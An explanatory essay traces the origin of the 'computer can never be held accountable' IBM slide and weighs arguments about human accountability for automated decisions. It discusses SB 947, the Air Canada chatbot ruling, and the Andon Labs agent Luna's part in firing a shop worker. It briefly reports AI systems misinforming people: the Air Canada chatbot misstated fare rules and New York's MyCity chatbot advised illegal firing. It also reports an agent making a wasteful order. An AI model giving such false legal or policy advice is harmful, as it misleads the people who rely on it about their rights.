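# "A computer can never be held accountable": the 1979 IBM slide and the arguments it is used in

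## What the slide says, where it came from and how it spread

The slide is a photographed sheet of paper with two sentences on it: "A computer can never be held accountable. Therefore a computer must never make a ..." People usually credit it to IBM and date it to 1979. The photograph reached Twitter in 2017, and people have since often cited it in arguments about software that decides who gets a loan or a job, and more recently about AI agents, which pursue a task by taking actions themselves, such as sending messages or spending money. Some who cite the slide conclude that a person must make such decisions. Others reply that an organisation has already decided, whatever its computer does, and still others that computers are easier to correct than people are.

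Being accountable means having to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The philosopher Trystan Goetze gives an example in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person can ask the financial adviser for reasons. If the reasons are poor, the applicant can object to the adviser, or to a supervisor or regulator, who may correct the decision and punish bad conduct. If a program replaces the adviser, the applicant may get no reasons and may not know whom to petition.

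Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and a company can be liable even when no one is personally to blame. Goetze mentions a proposal by Helen Nissenbaum, a computer ethicist, to make software developers strictly liable for their products, just as manufacturers of hazardous materials can be liable even when they did nothing wrong. A firm can therefore pay for harm its computer caused without anyone at the firm explaining what happened.

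A management decision, such as hiring, firing or spending, is one made with an organisation's authority over people or resources. A program makes such a decision when it picks which employees to dismiss, but not when it adds up a payroll. The slide's argument leaves out the premise that whoever makes a management decision must be accountable for it.

### The trail back to 1979

The slide's recent history is the best documented. A Twitter user with the handle @bumblebike posted the photograph of it on 17 February 2017. That date appears in both Know Your Meme's *A Computer Can Never Be Held Accountable* (2025), an entry in a user-written encyclopedia of internet jokes, and Book and Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023), a blog post that refers to an archived copy of the tweet. The programmer Simon Willison, who pieced together most of what is known about the slide in *A computer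 can never be held accountable* (2025), believes this tweet was the image's first appearance online.

The evidence for anything earlier is testimony. @bumblebike confirmed in another tweet that the page came from an internal IBM training in 1979. In December 2021 the same user wrote that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the page and most of their other belongings. The user had asked about the page the week before on a video call of "the retirees club", presumably IBM's, and found "almost no one the right age left".

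In June 2024 Willison asked on Twitter whether anybody knew the original source. Jonty Wareing, who had already been looking into it, replied that someone had found the page while going through their father's work documents, and that a flood had later destroyed it. Werdmuller (2024), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, recorded the exchange on 5 June. Wareing had also written to IBM's corporate archives in Poughkeepsie, New York. Max Campbell of the archives' reference desk replied that he had searched the collection several times without finding the presentation. He promised to look again that day but doubted he would find it with "so little information to go on". Wareing added that IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives. Willison published Campbell's letter on 3 February 2025.

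Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Two writers give the date of the first tweet, and one of them cites an archived copy. The text of a letter from a named archivist documents the failed search. @bumblebike is the only source for the year 1979, the internal training and the flood. The story of the father's papers comes from Wareing, who did not say who had told him. Werdmuller wrote that the original poster had confirmed Wareing's account some years before, but the words Willison quotes from the December 2021 tweet are about the flood and the retirees' club and don't mention a father.

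Know Your Meme describes the poster, @bumblebike, as a former IBM employee, and a contributor to Metabunk, a forum where people examine doubtful claims, reports that the poster claimed to have worked at IBM and in user-experience design. This need not contradict the story of the father, since parent and child may both have worked there. The remark about retirees of "the right age" would also fit a poster younger than the people who took the course. This explanation is a guess, and none of the accounts names the father, the office or the course. The sheet survived for about two years after the tweet, but no account mentions anyone other than its owner examining it.

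### The print showing through the paper

Besides the two sentences, the photograph shows faint print coming through the sheet. The image description in *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), a blog post with the same title as Willison's, notes that this "ghost text" is mirrored. The print is therefore most likely on the back of the same sheet, since print on the next page of a stack would read the right way round.

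Readers deciphered what they could of the hidden text, and a Metabunk contributor compiled the results. One passage, headed "The computer mandate", has entries for the computer's authority, responsibility and accountability. Its authority is whatever "the social environment within which it operates" grants it. Its responsibility is to do what the programmer specified in advance whenever someone instructs it to, and its accountability is "none whatsoever".

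A second passage is about mandates in general. A mandate with too little authority does not provide the tools to take advantage of "the leverage", and one with too little responsibility has too little leverage for the risks. A third kind of mandate is a "form of suicide". The transcribers could not read what this third mandate lacks, which is the most important word in the passage, and supplied "little accountability" in brackets. Their guess is sensible, because the two sentences before it deal with authority and responsibility in the same order as the entries on the computer.

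The last passage lists seven "travesties": the company as ogre, the company as idiot, the company as crook, the salesman as laundryman, the customer as employee, the computer as manager and the computer as god.

It is unclear how much of this material belongs to the same document as the slide, because the Metabunk contributor also links to further images from a Mastodon user without explaining who took them. Know Your Meme offers some support for the passage on mandates. Its copies of the photograph have garbled captions, apparently produced by text-recognition software. One copy is a blank template, with part of the lettering removed so that people could add their own, but its caption still contains the words "of suicide", followed by a scrambled phrase that could well be "the computer mandate". So at least part of the transcription matches print in the slide's own photograph. The list of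 travesties probably belongs with the rest, since "computer as manager" is exactly what the line forbids, but the only evidence for it is the forum thread.

If the transcription is right, the line was one step in a lesson about how to give people jobs. The course apparently taught that a mandate has three parts and fails when any of them is too small. A computer has no accountability, and it has only the authority that people choose to give it. Making it a manager would therefore give it a defective mandate. The word "suicide" suggests that the teacher was thinking of the harm to the organisation as much as of any harm to the person affected. "Management decision" would then mean the kind of decision a manager makes. The list mentions a salesman and a customer, so the course may have been for sales staff, which would suit Wareing's remark about branch offices.

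Another Metabunk contributor takes the line to mean that a computer would decide narrowly, miss the big picture and ruin everything, and considers who gets into trouble afterwards irrelevant. The worry is reasonable, but the hidden text gives this reading little support, since the entries on the computer concern its standing in an organisation and never mention the quality of its judgement.

### Whether the page is genuine

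The hidden text is also the best evidence that the page is real. A hoaxer in 2017 would have had to write a page of management-course prose, print it on the back of the sheet and leave it almost illegible, on the chance that somebody would reverse the image and read it. The Metabunk contributor who gathered the transcriptions adds that the sheet has punched holes and that the poster seems to have photographed it on their own knees, and concludes that an internal training document is more likely than an elaborate hoax. That seems right, but neither IBM nor a year appears in the transcribed text. The text makes it probable that the page is a handout from a real course, while the company and the date still depend on @bumblebike's word.

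The line suits IBM and the period. In the 1960s the company advertised with the motto "Machines should work. People should think." O'Toole (2025), in *Machines Should Work. People Should Think*, traced the motto to 1968. Morris (2025) replied the next day, under the same title, with advertisements in *Business Week*, *Newsweek*, *Forbes* and other magazines that all appeared to date from 1967, though he attached "usual caveats" to the dates. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by IBM* lists the motto as an advertising slogan that Frederic Withington quoted in his 1969 book *The Real Computer*. The motto divides work between people and machines much as the slide does, but it gives no reason for the division and does not mention accountability.

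Works from closer to 1979 resemble the slide more. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom. His conclusion is close to the slide's, but his reason is different. *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, a 1977 report from the University of British Columbia, observed that computer systems had already altered or replaced many managerial functions, and considered the ethical issues this raised. "Computer as manager" would therefore have been a current concern for a trainer in 1979.

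The slide format also fits IBM. IBM (1973) supplied its executives with a slide show and a script for talks to local audiences, so the company already used words on slides to teach and speak. Its managers were also used to being lectured about taking responsibility. In a briefing in November 1958, Thomas J. Watson Jr., then head of IBM, told them that the company's agent had promised a low wall to a neighbour of a planned office building. The plans changed, nobody told the neighbour, and IBM had to pay him a large sum. Watson's moral was "an acknowledgment of personal responsibility for what we say and do".

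This evidence shows that someone at IBM could have written the line in 1979, but not that someone did. Related ideas were also in print later, so the line would have suited 1985 or 2017 as well. In 1985 Brian Cantwell Smith told a conference on unintended nuclear war that people are not provably "correct" either, and that this is why we hope they are responsible. *human error & the infallible computer* (Schaffer, Lana and Rovira, 2024), a mailing-list exchange, preserves the passage.

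The evidence against the page is that the original is lost and no printing from before 2017 is known. Book and Sword reports a definite memory of hearing the principle during computer science studies, but gives no date or wording. An obvious place to look for a printed version is IBM's *Thirty Years of Management Briefings 1958 to 1988* (1988), which collects the messages that the company's chief executives, including Watson, sent to all its managers. Even a complete search of that volume could not settle the matter, because the slide may have come from a branch office rather than a chief executive, and the editors removed a few briefings after policy changed.

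People also tend to attribute sayings to IBM. The best known is the prediction that there was a world market for about five computers, attributed to Watson or to his father, who ran the company before him. Quote Investigator's *I Think There Is a World Market for About Five Computers* (2026) found no match earlier than a 1981 collection of mistaken predictions, whose compilers cited no precise source and did not make clear which Watson they meant. Quote Investigator judges the quotation apocryphal. The evidence for the slide is better, because somebody photographed a physical piece of paper.

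The page is probably what @bumblebike took it for, a sheet from an IBM training course of about that time, although one reliable document could still prove the date or the company wrong. The case for treating it as IBM policy is much weaker. If Wareing is right about the branch offices, it may have been one instructor's handout for a single class.

### How it spread and how the credit hardened

The first tweet drew more than 5,500 likes and 2,200 retweets, according to Know Your Meme. A cleanly cropped version posted on 20 January 2022 reached a wider audience, with over 39,300 likes and 7,200 retweets, and became the copy that later posters used. Know Your Meme attributes the slide's success mostly to the boom in artificial intelligence and names ChatGPT among the causes. But ChatGPT can't explain the first surge, because OpenAI released it in November 2022, ten months after the cropped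 version was posted.

Parodies followed within weeks. On 27 February 2022, a Tumblr user posted a version joking about robot fetishism, which got more than 13,200 likes. In January 2025, a Bluesky user joined an argument about AI-generated art with a version in which a computer can never be "spiteful or horny" and must therefore never make art. It got over 11,500 likes in three days. Another version reverses the original argument, making the computer's lack of accountability the reason to let it decide.

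As the picture spread, the credit beneath it became more specific. @bumblebike had referred to an internal training. In April 2023, Goetze's essay in the Blog of the APA opened with the slide and credited it to "an IBM presentation" of 1979, based on a tweet from CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory. On 31 January 2025, the line appeared on IBM's website at the head of an article for businesses. The article, *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), credited it to "IBM Training Manual, 1979" and gave no source. Companies issue manuals, so calling it a manual is a stronger claim than calling it a page from a training course, and a reader could easily take the credit as IBM's confirmation. But IBM's archivist had searched for the page several times without finding it, so the credit more likely reached IBM's website from the internet.

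Later sources then described the line's origin with more certainty than the research supported. Thirteen days after Willison published the archivist's letter, the blog post *A computer can never be held accountable* reported that he had "tracked it down to a training manual from 1979", although Willison had described a search that failed to find the source. The line reached the research literature the same year. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a paper on using language models to probe computer systems for weaknesses, attributes it to "a 1970's IBM manual". The paper omits the word "held" from the quotation and cites a blog post from December 2022.

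Other changes to the wording distort the meaning more. The image description in Book and Sword has "responsible" instead of "accountable". The Metabunk thread starts with a version in which a computer may make no "administrative or executive decision" because it "cannot be held liable", and another contributor corrects it at once. The word "liable" makes the argument much weaker, because a company can be liable for what its computer does, and a court can order the company to pay without holding the computer liable.

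Williamson (2025), in the 10 November editorial *Machines Know But Don't Care*, reworded the line as a ban on giving any computer "the power of making a management decision". He attributed this wording to an internal training manual, then called it a memo a few sentences later. An undated blog post, *Don't let machines make decisions*, attributes the line to "a manager working at IBM", though nothing in the slide's known history indicates who wrote it.

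People were still sharing the slide in 2026. On 2 May, Wilson (2026) shared it with other software testers in *History reminds us*, describing it as part of a 1979 IBM presentation, and a colleague replied that it "feels very relevant".

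## The case for keeping the decision with a person

With its missing premise filled in, the slide's argument has three steps:

1. A computer can never be held accountable.
2. Only someone who can be held accountable may make a management decision.
3. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so a critic has to reject one of them. The first step is a claim about computers, but the second is a rule about organisations and needs its own justification, because someone could agree that a computer can't be held accountable and still let it approve small expense claims.

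### Why the decider should be accountable

The most familiar reason is that the person affected, like the loan applicant in Goetze's example, needs someone to appeal to. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) measured how much people want this. The study showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which one they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, whether an applicant could appeal, and a few other features.

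Respondents were about 27 percentage points more likely to pick a system if a person made the final decision, roughly the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. A right to have a person review a rejection added about 16 points, whether the system made few mistakes or many. If applicants wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, that right should have added more when mistakes were common. The choices were hypothetical and respondents didn't have to give anything up for the safeguards, so the experiment can't show how much they would give up. But it suggests that an employer who replaces a recruiter with a more accurate program still takes away something applicants value.

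A person who can suffer for a bad decision also has a motive to take care. A manager who could lose their job over an unfair dismissal will probably check the facts first, but a program has no job to lose. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) include this motive in their definition of control. They hold that nobody controls a system unless some person can notice that it is going wrong, object, halt it and undo what it did, and also "has something to lose" by failing to act. They accept that fear can also make decisions worse, as when a surgeon keeps the death rate down by refusing sicker patients. They would therefore judge decision-makers on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, even if the outcome was bad. Those who think computers are easier to correct than people reply that punishment is only a means to better decisions.

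A person can also refuse an order. If a director tells a manager to sack someone for joining a union, the manager can say no, and the director then has to find someone more compliant. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two examples of this power to refuse. In a rocket launch, a "no-go" from any station stops the launch, and on a Toyota line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished. AI models can decline requests too, but their developers don't want them to have the last word. Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct of September 2026 forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree with that rule, but ask who then controls the switch. If the model has to give way, only a person can keep refusing.

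### Softer versions of the rule

Some people accept the slide's reasoning but want a weaker rule than its ban. In a comment to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published in *Accountability with AI*, the blogger sudo-nano starts from the same premise but concludes only that computers "must not make decisions unsupervised", and that a person should review and approve their suggestions before anyone acts on them.

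The comment's example is a program that assigns college rooms. It gives a plan one point for each student in a preferred room and subtracts 1,000 points for putting a wheelchair user upstairs. A plan that gives 1,002 students a preferred room but puts one wheelchair user upstairs scores 2, so it ranks above a plan in which every room is acceptable but only one student gets a preferred room, which scores 1. Without a reviewer, nobody would notice the problem until the student arrived. But the programmer could also prevent it by ruling out inaccessible rooms, so the example is better evidence for checking than for accountability. The comment's other reason, which is closer to the slide, is that unscrupulous people could hand unethical decisions to a computer and escape liability for the damage.

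Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named individual to own every consequential decision about frontier AI, the most advanced systems: "Not the model. Not 'the organisation.' A name." Before anyone acted on a decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. Every AI agent would also have an owner on record, who would state its purpose in one line. The agent would get only the permissions that purpose requires, and it would stop on a set date unless someone renewed it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "the name is decoration" if the record can't lead to consequences.

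Both proposals drop the slide's ban. Sudo-nano's rule lets a computer choose as long as somebody approves the choice. The rule for agents lets a computer make thousands of choices that nobody looks at, because its owner is accountable for starting it and letting it run.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California turned a version of the rule into law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said that "No worker should ever be fired or disciplined by a robo boss" (Kobie, *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, 2026). The enacted text is more permissive than his statement suggests (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026).

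Under the act, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer who relies "primarily" on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The legislature defined neither word. "Solely" presumably covers a firing in which no person takes part, and "primarily" covers one in which a manager acts mostly because of a score. If the score was just one of several considerations, the employer does not have to assign a reviewer or notify the employee.

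Employers therefore have a reason to describe their software as a minor influence. The act counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used the system to make the decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But this clause applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the act uses the phrase "disciplinary or termination decision". The wording is probably left over from an earlier draft, and an employer could argue that the clause does not cover firing.

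The reviewer must corroborate the decision using the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. The reviewer may therefore rely on the system's data alone. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing someone for long idle periods that a faulty scanner recorded. A reviewer who checks only the scanner's log will find the same idle periods. If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision.

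The employer must give the employee a separate written notice, in plain language, with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also give contact details for someone who can provide more information, who need not be the reviewer. On request, the employer must describe the employee's own data that the system used. The act does not entitle the employee to the reviewer's reasons or to an appeal. The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the act, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages.

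Newsom had vetoed McNerney's earlier bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. His veto message, in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. He also thought that banning customer ratings as a system's main input would remove a useful way to reward employees. He shared McNerney's concern about automated firing and discipline, but first wanted to see how well forthcoming privacy regulations dealt with it. He did not object to human review itself.

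SB 947 is narrower than the vetoed bill, SB 7 (final text in LegiScan's *CA SB7*, 2025). SB 7 would have made employers warn workers 30 days before first using such a system, and it covered independent contractors as well as employees. It would also have required more of the reviewer, who had to "compile and review other information" relevant to the decision, if there was any. *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* described the new bill as requiring "independent verification", but the press release from McNerney's office when the bill passed mentioned only "verification". The new law is stronger in one respect, because it forbids employers to use an output that the reviewer has found to be wrong, and SB 7 did not.

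The European Union adopted a related rule in 2016, in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As Wang and colleagues summarise it, people have a limited right not to have software alone decide about them, and they can challenge the result and ask for a person to step in. The right to challenge goes further than SB 947, but SB 947 also regulates decisions that rest mainly, not solely, on software.

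Both laws are much narrower than the slide's ban. SB 947 does not require a person to make decisions about hiring, promotion or spending, and even when firing someone, an employer may rely mainly on the software's output. The right in Article 22 has exceptions, and it does not cover decisions in which a person takes a real part.

### A signature is not a decision

One objection to all these rules is that a person can approve a decision without making it. A manager who approves forty recommendations for dismissal in a morning has probably decided very little. The organisation can still name someone as accountable, so the second step of the argument looks satisfied.

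Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person who barely controlled an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. This is the opposite of a responsibility gap, where no person had enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed. Under the standard in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), naming a manager as responsible does not amount to human control if the manager neither understands the system nor can change it. SB 947 avoids part of the problem by fining the employer rather than the reviewer, but it does not stop an employer from blaming the reviewer internally.

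The objection depends on how often reviewers go along with a faulty system. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people who screened résumés for 16 jobs. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants had no advice in the first round, then saw simulated AI recommendations with no, moderate or severe racial bias in the later rounds.

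Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. HR Dive reports that their choices matched the bias of moderately biased advice, whichever group it favoured, and were only slightly less biased than severely biased advice. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* has the most quoted figure in its headline, but 90% is best read as an upper end because the results varied with the severity of the bias. One remedy the researchers identified reduced bias by 13%.

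This was a hard test for a reviewer. The qualified candidates were equally good, so any single choice among them was defensible, and the bias showed only across many choices. Reviewers might do better at spotting a false entry in a personnel file. The study was also a laboratory exercise in which no rejected candidate could complain, so the results don't show how people behave when they have to answer for their choices. But a real manager who sees one case at a time would find this kind of bias just as hard to notice. The researchers' own Brookings article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, concludes that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short.

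Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. In an experiment for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were just as likely to follow a system that was not programmed for fairness as one that was, according to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025).

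### What a reviewer needs

Defenders of human review reply that these results are evidence against bad review. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI in recruitment, treats a nominal human in the loop as weak evidence of oversight unless people have the time, authority and information to correct the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues list the same conditions and add independence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that reviewers have authority in practice only if overruling the system doesn't harm their careers, as it could where the employer measures them by how many cases they get through.

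Some evidence suggests that information matters to oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks and did not produce evidence that could have revealed the defects. The reviewer with the scanner log would be in a similar position.

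The evidence on authority is less encouraging. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector firms, where managers who seemed to overrule a job test's recommendations more often hired worse people on average. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the power to refuse does not by itself improve decisions. Someone who accepts the second step of the argument could tolerate somewhat worse decisions in exchange for having a person answer for them, though the slide sets no limit on how much worse they could be.

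SB 947 only partly meets these conditions. It does not guarantee the reviewer independent information, because it allows them to rely on the system's own data. It also sets no minimum review time, no limit on how many cases one person may handle, and no training requirement.

The act does better on the power to refuse, because a reviewer who finds the output misleading can stop the employer from using it. The employer may still fire the employee on other grounds. The act forbids retaliation against employees who help enforce it. A reviewer punished for refusing to corroborate the output might be able to claim that protection, but the text does not mention reviewers. The employer also does not have to tell the fired employee who the reviewer was. An employer could probably comply by having one junior employee spend a few minutes on each case, reading the same data the software used.

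## The case that the organisation has decided, whatever its computer does

Another version of the line keeps the first sentence, that a computer can never be held accountable, but concludes that "all computer decisions are management decisions". Under this version, an organisation may let software choose whom to dismiss, but its managers are accountable for the choice as if they had made it themselves. Esoterikos Daimonas' *On the Paradox of Computational Accountability*, an anonymous and undated blog post, describes this reversal as a move "from prohibition to attribution".

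The two versions use "management decision" in different senses. On the slide it probably means the kind of decision a manager makes, such as hiring or firing, while in the reversed version it means any decision that management has to answer for. The slide's argument depends on the rule that only someone who can be held accountable may decide. The reversed argument depends on the rule that someone must be accountable for whatever an organisation leaves to its software. Under this second rule, the bank in the Blog of the APA's loan example could let a program refuse the applicant, but someone at the bank would still have to give reasons and correct a bad refusal.

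"All" is too strong. If a thief takes over a firm's payroll system and pays himself, the firm's managers have not decided to pay him, though they may have to explain their poor security. The reversed version is more plausible if it covers only decisions that a computer makes with authority the organisation gave it. That limit fits the print on the back of the slide, which apparently taught that a computer has only the authority its surroundings grant it.

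### How a ban can help people avoid blame

Those who prefer the reversed version worry that banning computers from making decisions gives companies a reason to argue about who decided. If a computer must not decide, a company can call its output a recommendation and have somebody approve it. If the software plainly did decide, a manager can blame it for exceeding its role. Under California's SB 947, an employer could similarly argue about how heavily it relied on its software. Under the reversed version, the employer gains nothing from these arguments because it is accountable for a dismissal either way.

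In his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that leaves nobody answerable for a decision. It separates the people who hear complaints from the people who could act on them. Software makes this easy, but an organisation can do it without a computer. A passenger who loses a seat on an overbooked flight can complain to the gate staff, but they are following a policy they did not write and cannot waive, and the complaint never reaches whoever wrote it.

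Ibrahim Diallo's dismissal is a good example. A previous manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system, and automated systems then removed him. His managers could neither explain the dismissal nor overrule it, according to The Conversation. The article blames old-fashioned, badly designed software and suggests that real AI could have saved him. Better software might well have caught the mistake, but his managers still could not have stopped the next one. On the reversed version, the company made the important decision earlier, when it set up a dismissal process that no manager could interrupt.

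A Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's attempt to blame a computer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page of the website, passengers could not claim the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

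In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts. Rivers also held the airline liable without requiring much explanation from it, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used.

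### The firing at Andon Market

In August 2026 an AI agent took part in the dismissal of a shop employee. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, had leased the shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge of it that April. Luna, which is built on Anthropic's model Claude, had $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. On 14 August Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, to its knowledge the first time an AI boss had done so. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the firing in TIME the same day. The title attributes the firing to Claude alone, although people did much of the work involved.

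Luna had written a staff handbook shortly before the hiring. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that under the handbook's attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The policy had force only because Andon Labs, the workers' legal employer, let Luna set the rules.

Luna then lost track of the handbook. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action for months. Nobody at Andon Labs seems to have chosen this leniency,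 and Luna hardly chose it either if the policy was missing from its memory. The company still had to answer for the result. The shop lost sales when it opened late, and a worker whose boss had overlooked 11 late arrivals had some reason to think lateness was acceptable.

Andon Labs' staff eventually stepped in and asked Luna to make "a deep memory search" for the guidelines, then to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna at first recommended a formal warning, the handbook's first penalty, and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. A staff member also had to tell it that the worker had already received warnings. People therefore raised the matter, supplied a fact that counted against the worker and kept prompting Luna after it recommended a milder penalty.

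Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, felt that the people behind the project had led Luna to fire the worker. That seems fair, though Luna's records contained other complaints. The worker had bought snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew permission, and had once planned to leave the shop unattended, dropping the plan when Luna objected.

People at Andon Labs then reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised dismissing the worker in a conversation, which meant a person had to do it (Pirate Wires, 2026). Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said the lab would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and that he did not think it was. This is a weaker test than deciding afresh, because a dismissal can be legal and ethical and still be a mistake. But Petersson also said that a human manager would have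 fired the worker much earlier, so he evidently agreed with the outcome.

Andon Labs could be called to account, even though it is hard to say whether Luna or the staff decided. *From Hire to Fire*, an article on AI and civil liability at work, notes that firing by AI can lead to claims for wrongful termination. The worker could bring such a claim against Andon Labs, but not against Luna, which has no money of its own. Regulators can also deal directly with the company. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm under another AI agent, and it passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, according to Fortune (2026).

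Companies that blame a computer usually do so to escape criticism. Andon Labs had a different reason to attribute the firing to its computer, because a first firing by an AI is good publicity for a firm that studies AI agents. The effect on the public account is similar. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the shop's financial losses to the AI's decisions and mentions the people's part in the firing only in passing.

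According to The Star, Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with other AI models and concluded that the most advanced would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. If the replays included the staff's prompts, they show what the models do when a person points them to a clear rule, but not whether any would have enforced it unasked. The replays also suggest that whoever chose the model influenced the outcome, since a weaker one might have kept the worker on. The Star names the model used as Claude Opus 4.8, but The Next Web names it as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

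The shop has better examples of a computer making management decisions alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the name of the agent, Luna, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreements with artists and changes to employees' schedules, and says that no human approved them first. The slide's ban would rule out all of these, since they commit the company's money and its workers' time. Under the reversed version, Andon Labs may leave these decisions to Luna but has to answer for the results, including Luna's order of 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom, 999 of which it then put on sale.

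Having a company to hold responsible does not always help the person with a complaint. In June two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs at the shop. Luna was offline, and the employee could not accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. Andon Labs was responsible, but its employee had no power to help, much like the staff at Davies's airport gate. The reversed version therefore also needs to require the organisation to provide someone who can put things right.

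### The responsibility gap

A more basic objection is that blaming the organisation at all may be unfair. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made this argument in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the common view that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets both conditions. If a lift fails because its cable is too thin, the maker could have foreseen it, and if it fails because the operator overloaded it, the operator could have.

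A machine that learns is different because it changes its behaviour in response to experience. By the time it causes harm, it may be following rules that nobody wrote and perhaps nobody can read. The maker could not predict what it would learn, and the operator could not foresee or prevent the error. Neither had the control and foresight that fair blame requires, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

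Today's language models do most of their learning before release, but the argument still applies to them, because nobody writes their answers in advance. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) points out that nobody at City Hall had written code telling it to say this. If Matthias is right, the claim that the city's managers decided to give this advice is a fiction, and an official who took the blame for it could be in a moral crumple zone.

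Defenders of the reversed version can reply that choosing to deploy a system is itself a decision. The officials could not have predicted the advice about tips, but they could have known that chatbots invent facts, and they used one for legal guidance anyway. A driver who shuts their eyes on a busy road is to blame for a crash even if they could not have foreseen which car they would hit. This reply works only where people could have foreseen the general kind of harm. It also implies that the officials are to blame more for taking the risk than for the result, so officials in another city who took the same risk and were lucky would have behaved just as badly.

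Matthias's argument also concerns blame, but accountability does not depend on blame. An organisation can owe people an explanation before anyone knows whether somebody was at fault, and one reason to ask for the explanation is to find out. "Nobody could have foreseen this" may be a good answer, but someone has to give it to a person who can check whether it is true.

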